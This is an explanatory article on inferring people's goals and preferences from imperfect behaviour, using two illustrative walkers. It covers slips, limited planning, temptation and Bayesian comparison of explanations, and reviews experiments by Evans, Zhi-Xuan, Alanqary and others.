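Alice could know every street, foresee exactly how hungry she will be, give the future its full weight, and still end up at D2. She might make a good plan and slip while carrying it out, as people do when they walk through the wrong door while deep in conversation. Or she might perfectly follow a plan that is poor because she didn't think it through.

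### Slips

Suppose Alice gets a utility of 6 from a donut at either shop and 10 from the café, and loses 0.1 for each step she walks. As before, D1 is two steps away, D2 is three, and the café is five by the short route. She doesn't discount future rewards or regret eating donuts.

Under the softmax rule, when she has two options, she takes the worse one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(alpha × gap))

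where the gap is the difference in expected utility. At alpha = 2 she takes an option that is worse by 1 about 12 percent of the time, and an option that is worse by 3 only about 0.25 percent of the time.

At D2's door the café is two steps away, so it is worth 9.8 to her, while the donut is worth 6. The gap is 3.8, so she goes into D2 by mistake about once in 2,000 walks. If she preferred donuts, passing D1 would leave her only 0.1 worse off, and she would pass it 45 percent of the time.

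The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of wrong exits and the number of corners. If a corner has three wrong exits, each worse than the right one by 1, she takes one of them 29 percent of the time. If she has to pass five corners, each with a single wrong exit that is worse by 1, she gets past all five without a mistake on only 53 percent of her walks.

An observer who doesn't know the risks of a route can mistake an optimal detour for an error. The textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* describes a hiker whose shortest path to a peak runs along the top of a steep hill. Softmax noise alone rarely makes her fall, so she can safely take that path. But if wind and mud give her a 10 percent chance of sliding sideways at every step, her best plan is to take the long way round.

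A softmax model treats slips as independent, so the chance that an Alice who prefers the café slips into D2 on both of two given days is about one in four million. An observer who sees her do it twice should look for another explanation. Real slips are not fully independent, since a tired person makes more of them all evening, but tiredness would send her through various wrong doors rather than the same one each time.

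### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Errors in the plan itself are hard to avoid because the number of possible plans grows quickly. With three ways to go at every corner, a walk past ten corners has 59,049 possible routes, and nobody compares them all.

One shortcut is to look only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, calls someone who does this a *finite horizon planner*, or a *greedy* or *myopic* one if she looks just one step ahead. It gives the example of a doctor who has time for a test and then a treatment. A greedy doctor would never order the test, because a test alone doesn't cure the patient.

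Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled such planners in a workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015). Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, reports that they included two kinds of greedy or myopic agent, and agents who estimate a plan's value by simulating it. They found everyday situations in which an observer who assumes optimal planning will misjudge what such an agent wants, and the error can become arbitrarily large.

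Here is what Alice would do from the starting point if she ignored everything beyond her horizon:

| Steps she looks ahead | What she can see | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No food | A guess |
| 2 | D1 (5.8) | D1 |
| 3 or 4 | D1 (5.8), D2 (5.7) | D1 |
| 5 or more | D1 (5.8), D2 (5.7), café (9.5) | Café |

With a fixed horizon, she has no reason to skip D1 and then stop at D2, and this doesn't depend on the exact numbers. D1 sells the same donut closer by, so whenever D2 is within her horizon at the start, a better option is too. Once she sets out for the café, every step brings it nearer, so it is still within her horizon as she passes D2. A walker who looks only one step ahead could wander past D1 and then notice D2 when she reached it, but only because her first step was a guess.

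A short planning horizon can still hide what Alice wants. If she plans only three steps ahead, she walks straight to D1, although she would prefer the café if she thought of it. An observer who assumed she had considered the whole map would conclude she preferred donuts.

A short horizon also stops people from trying new things. The textbook's example is a person who repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives her chocolate. The other always gives her champagne or always gives her nothing, and she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is champagne. Champagne is worth 20 to her, and the observer wants to know what chocolate is worth, c. Suppose she has T choices left and picks chocolate. If she plans well, she must think that chocolate every time is worth at least as much as trying the other option once and going back to chocolate if she gets nothing:

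cT ≥ 0.3 × 20T + 0.7 × c(T − 1)

With two choices left, c has to be at least 9.2, and with ten left it has to be at least 16.2, because she would have longer to benefit from champagne. But if she looks only one choice ahead, c only has to be at least 6, however many choices remain. An observer who wrongly assumes that she plans all ten choices ahead could therefore think she likes chocolate far more than she does. If champagne were worth 2,000 instead of 20, all three minimums and the possible error would be a hundred times larger.

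### Foresight that varies

Alice's walk makes more sense if she plans further ahead at some times than at others. Suppose that at home she plans five steps ahead and sets out for the café. At D2 she is distracted and looks only one step ahead. The café is two steps further on, so she compares a donut now with a step that seems to lead nowhere, and goes in for the donut.

This explanation constrains her tastes much less than hyperbolic discounting does. She sets out for the café if it is worth more than 6.3 to her, and she stops at D2 no matter how much more it is worth, because at D2's door she doesn't think of the café at all. A hyperbolic discounter who liked the café enough would walk past the donut.

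*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, by Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, tracked people's mouse movements as they planned and found that they adapted their planning strategies to the circumstances. This does not show that people think less when they reach a donut shop. The explanation also needs a reason for Alice to replan at D2, because she would have kept walking if she had followed the plan she made at home. And if an observer can pick a new planning horizon for her at every corner, he can explain many walks, including ones she would never take.

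### Judging from a few imagined outcomes

Another way to save effort is to imagine a few possible outcomes of a choice and average their values. Computer scientists call this Monte Carlo simulation. Its errors come from the small number of simulations, so they depend on how much the outcomes vary.

Say the café serves a meal worth 12 on 80 percent of days and a meal worth 2 on the other 20 percent, which still averages 10. Alice knows these odds, but before each decision she imagines just one visit. At the start, she imagines the good meal 80 percent of the time and sets out for the café. At D2 she imagines another visit, and 20 percent of the time she pictures the bad meal and prefers the donut. So she skips D1 and stops at D2 on 16 percent of her walks, even though she always takes the option that looks best to her.

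More simulations make her more reliable. If she imagines three visits at D2's door, her chance of wrongly preferring the donut falls to about 10 percent. With ten visits it is below 1 percent.

These errors can also consistently go in one direction. If an outcome has a 5 percent chance of happening, someone who imagines three outcomes will miss it 86 percent of the time. She will usually act as though rare accidents never happen, and an observer could easily conclude that she likes taking risks or doesn't know the odds.

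### Planning in pieces

People often plan part of a journey, carry out that part and then plan some more. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a model of this and a method for inferring goals from it. A person in the model has a single goal and goes through these steps:

1. She checks whether her current plan covers the situation she is in. If it does, she takes the next planned action without further thought.
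2. If the plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, she draws a random search budget, which is the number of possible situations she will examine before she stops thinking.
3. She searches for a route to the goal until she finds one or uses up the budget.
4. She adds the route to the last situation she examined to her plan, even if it stops short of the goal, and starts to follow it.

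The budget follows a negative binomial distribution: she may lose patience after each situation she examines, and she stops once she has lost it a set number of times. In the main tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave her a 5 percent chance of losing patience after each situation and had her stop the second time it happened. She then examines 38 situations on average, but about one time in ten she examines fewer than ten.

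Her search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. It scores each situation s by

f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

where c(s) is the cost of getting there and h(s) is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always examines the situation with the lowest score next. In the noisy version she picks a situation with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so a higher γ makes her search more erratic. This resembles the softmax rule, but the randomness is in what she thinks about. Once she has a plan, she follows it exactly.

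When the goal is beyond a fixed horizon, a walker has no basis for choosing a direction, because nothing in view has any value. The person in the new model has a rough guess h(s) at the distance to the goal, so she still heads for whatever looks closer to it, which can lead her into a trap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the trap with a maze of coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key opens only one door. A person who wants the blue gem uses her first key on a door that brings her nearer to it. She needed to collect two more keys first, and now she can't reach them. Her guess took no account of the doors, so she had no warning.

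Alice's walk is possible in this model if she wants a donut. Suppose she examines only one situation before she moves and guesses distances correctly, and each step adds 1 to a route's score, where lower is better. The side street to D1 then scores 2 and the road to D2 scores 3. If γ = 1 and she considers only these two, she starts down the road to D2 about 27 percent of the time and never turns back. At γ = 0.1, the value in the main tests, she does so less than once in 20,000 walks. If her goal is the café, the model explains her walk poorly because it includes no second goal to tempt her. She would enter D2 only if her search went badly wrong.

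To infer a goal, the observer keeps several hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As the person moves, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit her actions, and extends a plan only when her actions go beyond it. The observer therefore doesn't have to find the best route to every possible goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with a softmax observer, which they gave the complete paths in advance to make its calculation feasible. A quarter of the way through paths in the gem maze, their method ranked the true goal first 74 percent of the time, against 44 percent for the softmax observer. Three quarters of the way through, the softmax observer did so 80 percent of the time and their method 74 percent. Some of these paths came from their own planning model, which favours their method. But their method also did well on paths produced by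 five people. Three quarters of the way through those paths in the gem maze, it ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time, where guessing would score 33 percent.

### How observers interpret other people's mistakes

A pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to infer goals from ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The planning model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with participants' average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the softmax observer's. On one path, the person doubled back for a second key. Participants inferred from this that she wanted the blue gem, while the softmax observer still rated the yellow one more likely. Softmax noise makes it fairly likely that someone will undo her own steps for no reason, so her turning back was only weak evidence of her goal under that model.

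*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to three kinds of mistake. A person can plan badly, as before. She can slip, which in this model means taking one of the other available actions at random. Unlike with a softmax slip, a very bad action is as likely as a slightly bad one. She can also briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, as when she tries to spell "cower" and spells "cwoer".

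When someone leaves the house without her keys, how far she gets before turning back helps people tell a slip from a bad plan. She probably just made a slip if she turns back after one step, but she probably failed to plan if she gets all the way to the bus stop first.

For their first experiment, Alanqary and colleagues made 16 animated paths through the gem maze. Some were efficient, and others included slips, short-sighted plans that forced the character to double back, or planning errors that put the gem permanently out of reach. The animations paused at chosen points, and participants picked the gem or gems that the character most likely wanted. Participants earned more money the more probability they gave to the right gem. The researchers analysed the answers of 18 of the 20 participants.

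In one animation, the character wants the red gem but wastes a key on the first of two doors, which leaves her stuck at the second. Participants recognised her goal as soon as she opened the first door, even though they could see that she would never reach it. At that moment, the softmax observer assigned a lower probability to the red gem and a higher one to the yellow gem, the only one she could still reach without a key.

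Over all 16 animations, the model that allowed for both planning errors and slips had a correlation of 0.88 with participants' judgements, the highest of the models tested. It did best on both kinds of planning error. Models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on the animations with slips, but much worse on those with planning errors.

In the second experiment, characters stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Each participant watched 10 of 16 animations, which paused after every two actions. Alanqary and colleagues analysed answers from 27 of the 32 participants. The model with all three kinds of mistake correlated at 0.89 with their judgements. When a character spelled "cwoer", participants identified "cower" as soon as all its letters were in the stack. The softmax observer assigned equal probability to "cower" and "power" until the character had corrected the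 spelling.

The case for modelling bad plans was weaker here. The softmax observer matched people well even on the animations with planning errors, and the full model did slightly worse than some simpler ones on both planning errors and slips. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that the planning errors were brief enough to be easily explained as slips, since a character had to undo only one or two actions to fix them.

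The correlations probably overstate how well all the models match people's answers, because Alanqary and colleagues adjusted each model's settings separately for every animation to get the closest match. They also designed the animations to contain the mistakes that the full model describes. The failed paths in the gem maze are still strong evidence against relying on softmax noise alone, since the softmax observer's estimates moved in the wrong direction even with its settings adjusted. But the participants were judging cartoon characters, so the experiments show how people interpret bad planning but don't show how often people like Alice actually plan that way.

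## How does an observer weigh the explanations against each other?

Alice's walk and Beth's each have several possible explanations, and almost any of them can fit with suitable utilities, so an observer has to work out how probable each one is. Evans and colleagues treat each combination of beliefs, tastes, discounting and noise as a single hypothesis and use Bayes' rule to compare them all.

### Describing a whole walker

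In their model, a hypothesis is a complete description of someone who might have taken the walk. It has five parts:

- p(s), the probabilities she gives to the states of the world before she sets out
- U, her utilities for the places to eat
- Y, her type, which is a non-discounter, a naive discounter or a sophisticated discounter
- k, how steeply she discounts
- alpha, how reliably she takes the action that looks best to her

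One hypothesis might describe a sophisticated Beth with k = 1 who loves the café's food and knows that the Noodle Shop is closed. Another might describe a Beth who doesn't discount, loves noodles and is nearly sure that the shop is open. The likelihood of the walk under each hypothesis is the product of the probabilities of her steps.

Under the prior, all values of each part are equally likely, within limits that the researchers choose. The parts are also independent, so before the walk, knowing that Beth loves noodles would not help the observer judge whether she knows the shop's hours.

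Utilities, beliefs, k and alpha can take any value in a range, so Evans and colleagues replace each range with a grid of values and score every combination. This method, called exact enumeration, uses no random sampling, but it is practical only for small problems. Suppose the grid has ten values for each of three utilities, one belief, k and alpha. With three types of walker, that makes three million combinations, and the program must compute a plan for each. Giving every restaurant both an immediate and a delayed utility raises the number to three billion.

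To find the probability that Beth wrongly thought the shop was open, the observer adds the posterior probabilities of every combination in which she thought so, whatever her tastes or type. The observer can also infer what she likes without first deciding what she believed.

Evans and colleagues applied the model to Alice's walk, assuming that she knew the streets and that the two donut shops were identical. Two explanations remained plausible: either Alice was a naive discounter, or her choices were very noisy.

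### Why finely balanced utilities count against an explanation

A discounter takes Alice's or Beth's walk only if her utilities are finely balanced. The observer doesn't know her utilities in advance, so he has to average over them:

P(walk | explanation) = Σ P(walk | U, explanation) × P(U)

The sum runs over all the utility settings on the grid. (The full calculation averages over k, alpha and her beliefs in the same way.)

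In the earlier example, Beth took the long route only if the café's delayed utility, R, was between 18.75 and about 33.3. If the observer considers every R from 0 to 100 equally likely, a little under 15 percent of the values fall in that range. So even if Beth were certain to take the long route at every value in the range, the probability of her walk under this explanation would be less than 0.15.

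An explanation isn't penalized for having many adjustable parts if most of their values lead to the walk that the observer saw.

The observer averages over Beth's possible utilities because he doesn't know her tastes. The tastes themselves are not a matter of chance, and if they lie in the narrow range, the explanation is true. If he had watched her choose meals for a month, he could average over a much smaller range of utilities. The penalty would then almost disappear if her tastes were in the narrow range, and the explanation would fail if they were not.

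A more serious worry is that the size of the penalty depends on the limits of the prior. About 29 percent of R's values would fit if R could only be between 0 and 50, but only about 7 percent would if it could be up to 200. The observer can't tell from Beth's walk which limits were reasonable, because they describe what he thought before he saw it. When temptation scores poorly in a model of this kind, part of the reason may be that the researchers allowed for a wide range of tastes.

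### Beth's walk in numbers

The numbers in this comparison are invented. Beth takes the long route, passes the closed Noodle Shop and eats at the café. Before seeing this, the observer considered three explanations equally likely.

Suppose that 15 percent of the utility settings fit Beth's walk if she was avoiding temptation. In those settings, she takes the long route with probability 0.9, which allows for a little noise. Under this explanation, her walk has a probability of 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135.

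If she wanted noodles and falsely believed that the shop was open, the walk fits every setting in which noodles are her favourite. Suppose that noodles are her favourite in a third of the settings. Multiplying a third by the same probability of 0.9 gives 0.30.

If her detour was just noise, she knew the shop was closed and D2 didn't tempt her. Suppose she is heading for the café in a third of the settings, and the long route is one unit of utility worse than the short one. With alpha at 2, she takes the long route by mistake with probability 0.119 when she is heading there, so the overall probability of the detour under this explanation is 0.119/3 ≈ 0.04.

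In all the other settings, the walk is unlikely enough for the observer to ignore. Bayes' rule then gives these posteriors:

| Explanation | Probability of the walk | Posterior with equal priors | Posterior if the false belief starts out ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding temptation | 0.135 | 28% | 66% |
| Noodles and a false belief | 0.30 | 63% | 15% |
| Noise | 0.04 | 8% | 19% |

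(The equal-prior column adds up to 99 percent because of rounding.)

Avoiding temptation and the false belief each give the walk a probability of 0.9 in their best settings, so an observer who compared only those settings would rate them equally. The false belief is the more probable explanation because more than twice as many of its settings fit the walk. If 30 percent of the settings for avoiding temptation fit the walk instead of 15 percent, the two explanations would be close, at 44 percent for avoiding temptation and 49 percent for the false belief.

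The last column shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the Noodle Shop has been boarded up for months and everyone in the neighbourhood knows it. A false belief then has a much lower prior probability, and avoiding temptation becomes the best explanation of the same walk. If the observer is certain that Beth knew about the closure, the only remaining explanations are avoiding temptation, at 77 percent, and noise, at 23 percent.

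Lowering alpha wouldn't make noise a much better explanation. At alpha = 0, Beth would take the long route half the time, but she would also choose at random at every later corner. With two options at each of seven steps, the probability of this exact walk would be less than 1 percent.

The assumption of independence probably makes the false-belief explanation seem more likely than it should. People who love noodles tend to know when the noodle shop is open. A prior that took this into account would give a lower probability to Beth both loving noodles and being wrong about when the shop is open, as this explanation requires.

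### What people made of the same walks

Evans and colleagues also showed the walks to people and asked them what the walker was doing.

In Experiment 1, which had 120 participants, one group judged Alice's walk and another judged Beth's. Both groups knew that the walker had accurate knowledge, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested she preferred the Vegetarian Café. Each group scored four explanations from 1 to 3. The explanations for Alice's walk were that the donut tempted her, she wanted variety, she preferred donuts, and the café was too far away. Those for Beth's were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, liked the longer walk, and wanted to try the noodles. The explanations with the highest average scores were temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth.

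In Experiment 2, participants saw no earlier episodes, and the walker's beliefs could be wrong. Alice might also prefer one donut shop to the other, and the Noodle Shop on Beth's route was closed. This time participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. The researchers sorted these into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". Some people mentioned temptation, including one who wrote that it was "too much to fight", but false beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations for both walks. Few answers fell into "other".

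The model's three highest-scoring explanations were the same as people's for both walks. Evans and colleagues suggest that temptation scored lower in the model because it requires a narrow range of utilities.

Participants preferred the temptation explanation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2, and the two results are consistent. In Experiment 1, they knew that the walker had no false belief about the shops, which ruled out a strong rival explanation. The earlier episodes also made it less likely that the walker simply preferred donuts, and they supported the temptation explanation's assumption that the walker liked the café. A Bayesian observer with the same information would also have found temptation more probable.

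But the experiments also differed in their response format. Participants in Experiment 1 read a prewritten temptation explanation, while those in Experiment 2 had to think of it themselves. This may not matter much, because the four explanations in Experiment 1 were among the most common that people had written in a pilot study. But Evans and colleagues didn't vary the information and the response format separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

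### How strong is the evidence?

The samples in Experiment 2 were small. If 40 percent of 31 people give a particular explanation, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 57 percent. The results show that people think of false beliefs, preferences and temptation, but they are too imprecise to rank these explanations reliably. They also come from two walks on one map. If D1 had been in plain view with a large sign, fewer people would presumably have said that Alice didn't know about it. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, with this map or another.

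The comparison between people and the model is also less direct than it appears, because the human results are the shares of people who gave each type of explanation, while the model's results are relative likelihoods. If all 40 people thought a false belief was slightly more probable than any other explanation, all 40 might write that down, giving it a share of 100 percent. A model that assigned the same probabilities might still score the false belief only slightly above the other explanations.

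The model's scores in Experiment 2 also leave out how likely each explanation was before the walk. Evans and colleagues calculated the probability of the walk given each explanation, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is equivalent to giving the explanations equal priors, but the explanations aren't equally likely under the prior on walkers. The researchers counted Alice as not knowing that D1 was open if she gave that a probability below 0.15. If every belief from 0 to 1 is equally likely, only 15 percent of walkers meet that condition, while half prefer D2 to D1. Weighting the explanations by these shares would have more than tripled the score for preference relative to the score for the false belief.

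### Explanations missing from the list

A posterior of 63 percent that the person held a false belief is relative to the explanations the observer considered. If the true explanation isn't one of them, its probability is distributed among those that are.

The five-part hypothesis leaves out habit. Alice may go past D2 because she goes that way every day, without planning anything. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, showed 264 people a map on which someone repeatedly took the shortest route home from work. After either two or eight trips, a shortcut opened. Participants predicted what the person would do, then learned that he had taken his old route and explained why in writing. Of those who had seen two trips, 43 percent used words such as "habit", "routine" or "usual", compared with 57 percent of those who had seen eight. These figures may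 overstate how many people meant habit, since someone who writes "he usually goes that way" might not mean that he acted without thinking. Still, many people offered an explanation that the model of Evans and colleagues can't represent.

People may also take a detour because of someone else. Alice may have gone into D2 because she saw a friend at the counter. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard tests of inverse planning usually leave out the social setting, even for actions that people often do around others, such as fetching food. It extends the method to pairs of people, so the observer can infer what each person wants and believes, and how much one values the other's welfare.

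Including such explanations would make the list more realistic, but each would add unknowns to average over. For example, an observer who included habit would need to know how often Alice had walked that way before, which the map doesn't show.

### Are people the right standard?

Nobody can check whether the model was right about Alice, because she is a figure on a map and has no real preferences. Evans and colleagues instead compare the model's inferences with people's judgments, both here and in a third experiment on choices over several trips. They assume that people are good at inferring what others want in simple, familiar situations. This is reasonable, but agreement with people's judgments shows only that the model's reasoning somewhat resembles theirs. If people misjudge detours, a model that matches them will make the same mistakes.

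Some evidence suggests that observers expect too much planning from others. Before Gershman and colleagues revealed the person's route home, 94 percent of participants who had seen two trips expected the person to take the shortcut, as did 86 percent of those who had seen eight. Real walkers may be much less efficient. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened up, although navigating a virtual maze isn't the same as walking home.

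Observers' answers also depend on how researchers ask. In a follow-up, Gershman and colleagues told 51 people about a commuter called Bob, mentioned that he might have formed a habit and asked how likely he was to take a new shortcut. When Bob had made only five trips, they gave him about a 30 percent chance of keeping to his old route. In the original experiment, which didn't mention habits, the figure after eight trips was about 15 percent. The procedures differed in other ways too, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the ready-made explanations in Experiment 1.

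An observer's judgment of Beth may also be biased. In *What's inside is all that counts*, Bermúdez, Murray and colleagues (2021) asked 147 people to judge students who stayed in to study while their friends went out. On a combined self-control scale from 0 to 100, participants gave an average of 90.4 to a student who resisted the invitation through effort and 75.8 to one who never saw it because she had used an app to lock her phone. A second study found that people also think of internal strategies, such as willpower, more readily than external ones. *Use and misuse of the self-control concept in the public sphere* describes a similar mismatch, in which people associate self-control with effort although avoiding temptation seems to work at least as well.

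Beth's longer walk is an external strategy of this kind. Participants in Experiment 2 may have overlooked it because it didn't come to mind, rather than because it requires finely balanced utilities. That would be a problem for Evans and colleagues' account, at least as a description of how people reason. The same explanation wouldn't account for the result for Alice, however, because she gave in to temptation, which people find easy to imagine.

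A better test would use walkers whose goals the researchers know, as Alanqary and colleagues did in their experiments on gems and lettered blocks. After the last two animations, they also asked participants whether the character had made a mistake. When the character had made one, 81 percent of participants noticed it in the gem maze and 70 percent in the block task. But participants correctly identified slips only 20 percent of the time, and Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake. This makes the written explanations in Experiment 2 harder to interpret, because a participant might have understood what Alice wanted and still given the wrong reason for her detour.

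Researchers can also simulate people whose biases they have set themselves. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who gave too much or too little attention to certain objects on the road. Each driver chose which objects to notice and then drove as though the others weren't there. The observer knew the rewards but not what a driver had noticed, and so averaged over the possibilities, much as Beth's observer averages over her utilities.

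From 125 drives per driver, the method inferred a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive. Parked cars mattered so much that drivers tended to notice them despite a bias to ignore them, so their driving showed little sign of the bias. An observer could similarly miss Alice's weakness for donuts if she had a strong reason to reach the café every time he watched her.

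Simulations provide the right answers that Experiments 1 and 2 lack, but the simulated drivers follow the same model that the observer uses to interpret them, so the test shows which biases he could detect if people worked that way. According to Kumar, the project behind the work of Evans and colleagues also planned to use real-world data and compare the algorithms' inferences with people's own judgements of their preferences. A real Alice could say whether she had known about D1, but she may be less reliable about why she went into D2 if she is naive about her own temptations.

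## How does the explanation chosen change the goal attributed?

Suppose a friend wants to help Alice and Beth get the meals they want. The right way to help depends on why they walked the way they did, because each explanation implies a goal.

| Walker | Explanation | Goal | Help that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | She didn't know D1 was open | A donut | Tell her about the nearer shop |
| Alice | She is naive about temptation | The café | Keep her away from both donut shops |
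| Alice | She stopped thinking ahead at D2 | The café | Remind her of the café at D2's door |
| Alice | She wanted a donut and missed the turning to D1 | A donut | Point out the turning |
| Alice | She likes D2's donuts better | A donut from D2 | None |
| Beth | She thought the Noodle Shop was open | Noodles if any shop has them, otherwise the café | Tell her it is closed |
| Beth | She was avoiding temptation | The café | Leave her route alone |
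| Beth | She slipped, or never considered the short route | The café | Show her the short route |
| Beth | She enjoys long walks | The café, by the long route | None |

A friend who guesses wrong about Alice may do little damage. Suppose Alice is naive, but her friend thinks she hadn't heard of D1 and walks her there. With the utilities used earlier, a donut is worth 0 without discounting and the café meal is worth 10. Alice would have got a donut at D2 on her own, so her friend leaves her no worse off but misses a chance to gain her 10.

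Beth reaches the café without help, so she has more to lose. If she took the long route out of carelessness, directions for the short route save her some walking, worth perhaps 1. If she took it to avoid D2 and now follows the directions, she ends up eating a donut and loses 10. Her friend should therefore give directions only if the chance that Beth was avoiding temptation is below one in eleven.

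In the invented comparison in the previous section, that chance was 28 percent. The most probable explanation, at 63 percent, was that Beth wrongly thought the Noodle Shop was open. A friend who acted on that explanation alone would recommend the short route for tomorrow, since the noodles are unavailable. But the expected loss from that recommendation is 0.28 × 10 = 2.8, which is more than the expected gain of about 0.7.

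A sophisticated Beth might ignore the directions, since she already knows the short route and has a reason to avoid it. She might also welcome a friend who took options away from her. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) describes a sophisticated person with β = 1/8 who has three periods to finish a task. This person can prefer a tax on finishing it, although the tax makes every payoff worse, because it changes what she will do later. Someone who believes she is time-consistent would never want such a tax. Alice expects to walk past D2, so she would see no point in help that kept her away from it.

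### Two donuts and one detour

In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues showed 50 people three trips by the same walker, who ate at a donut chain twice and at the Vegetarian Café once. On the café trip, the walker took Beth's long route. Participants judged which place the walker preferred.

Counting meals favours donuts by two to one, but the model gave a probability of 0.59 (± 0.05) to a preference for the café. The reason is that a donut is weak evidence about someone who may have given in to temptation, while a detour around a donut shop is strong evidence. Say that someone who prefers donuts buys one on 90 percent of such trips, and someone who prefers the café but is easily tempted does so on 50 percent. Two donuts then favour the first person by 3.24 to 1. If the second person is five times as likely to make the detour, all three trips together favour the café by about 1.5 to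 1. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

A model without time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred donuts. It could explain the detour only as noise, and because it inferred that the walker's choices were noisy, it could predict little about the next trip. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise in their own model, the probability that the walker preferred the café rose above 0.59.

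Among the participants, 54 percent (± 7) thought the walker preferred the café. That interval, 47 to 61 percent, includes 50 percent, so the result doesn't establish that most people would agree with the model. The interval may also be too narrow. If each of the 50 people gave one answer, the usual calculation gives a 95 percent interval of about ± 14, twice as wide.

The result counts against the idea that people simply add up meals, because then hardly anyone would have chosen the café. But people who were only guessing would also have split about evenly. Evans and colleagues point to their first two experiments, in which participants explained Beth's walk as avoiding temptation. That makes pure guessing less likely, although other explanations were more common in the second experiment.

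### What a wrong bias model costs

An observer with the wrong model of a person's biases can misread behaviour that looks ordinary. In a blog post on this problem, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. She may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. A doctor could help by correcting her belief in the first case and relabelling the bottles in the second, but in the third the drug already does what she wants.

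Steinhardt and Evans also simulated the earlier procrastination problem with a nine-day deadline. After six days of delay, the noise-only observer was again confident that the person didn't care about the task. An assistant who relied on this conclusion might take the task off her to-do list with three days left, when a reminder would be most useful. When she finished on the last day, the observer's average estimate of the task's value went back almost to where it had started.

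An observer may attribute the wrong goal to someone and still predict her behaviour well. Suppose she spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 percent of days. One who understands her goal could be right every day, but a small error elsewhere in his model could bring his accuracy below 99 percent. Comparing the two models by accuracy would then favour the wrong goal.

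One might reply that the details of her work would reveal her goal, since someone studying for an exam chooses different pages from someone who likes reading. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but warn that a more realistic model doesn't always predict better. For years, the programs that best predicted the next word in a sentence treated language as little more than a chain of words, although linguists had good reason to think sentences have a tree structure.

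Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, studied a case where the wrong model leads to harmful help. A simulated dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut has a utility of 1 and the kale 0 under her impulsive System 1, while the donut has −1 and the kale 1 under her deliberate System 2. She chooses by System 2 utility minus a self-control penalty, equal to ψ times the System 1 utility she forgoes. If both snacks are in front of her, the kale is worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so she eats the kale only if ψ is at most 2.

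Peysakhovich set ψ at 5 and placed the two snacks on a grid. When the dieter started close to the donut, she ate it. When she started in the far corner, she walked around the donut to reach the kale, as Beth did. The observers saw 50 noisy walks and knew the true discount rates. Peysakhovich repeated the test 16 times.

An observer who assumed the dieter was a rational actor concluded that she liked donuts, because his model had no other way to explain why she ate them when they were near. An observer with the correct two-system model found that only her System 1 liked them. The two-system model has two versions, which differ in whether System 1 anticipates System 2's later choices. An observer who wrongly assumed that it did still ranked the snacks correctly for System 2, but one who wrongly assumed that it did not made the same mistake as the rational-actor observer.

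If the rational-actor observer could give the dieter either a donut or nothing, he would give her the donut, which System 2 values at −1. Peysakhovich argues this from the utilities the observer inferred, without simulating the gift or its effects. The gift harms the dieter only if System 2's utility is her true utility, as Peysakhovich assumes.

### How wrong can the model be?

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared a wider range of biases, including optimism, loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting and two forms of short-sightedness. They used simulated people whose biases and utilities they could set. Their first tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 situations, two actions and 64 possible sets of utilities. Each observer's score was the probability that observer gave to the true set after watching a simulated person.

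An observer who assumed softmax noise when the person had some other bias did far worse than one who knew her bias. Some of these observers would have done better to ignore what they saw and keep their prior. But an observer who knew the kind of bias and misjudged its strength often did much better than one who assumed noise. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for the other (a fixed horizon or very steep discounting) was better than assuming noise. An observer who suspects that Alice discounts hyperbolically may therefore learn a good deal without knowing her exact k.

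The mathematical results seem less encouraging. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to the wrong reward. They also cite a 2023 result that a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward when the choice of action is continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. These results are compatible with the simulations, because proving what can go wrong doesn't establish how large the errors usually are.

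An observer can also infer the wrong reward but the right goal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an observer who is wrong only about the level of softmax noise infers a rescaled version of the true reward. If a person's alpha is 1 and the observer assumes it is 2, he will infer utilities half their true size but still rank the café and the donut in the right order. But an observer who mistakes temptation for noise can reverse the order.

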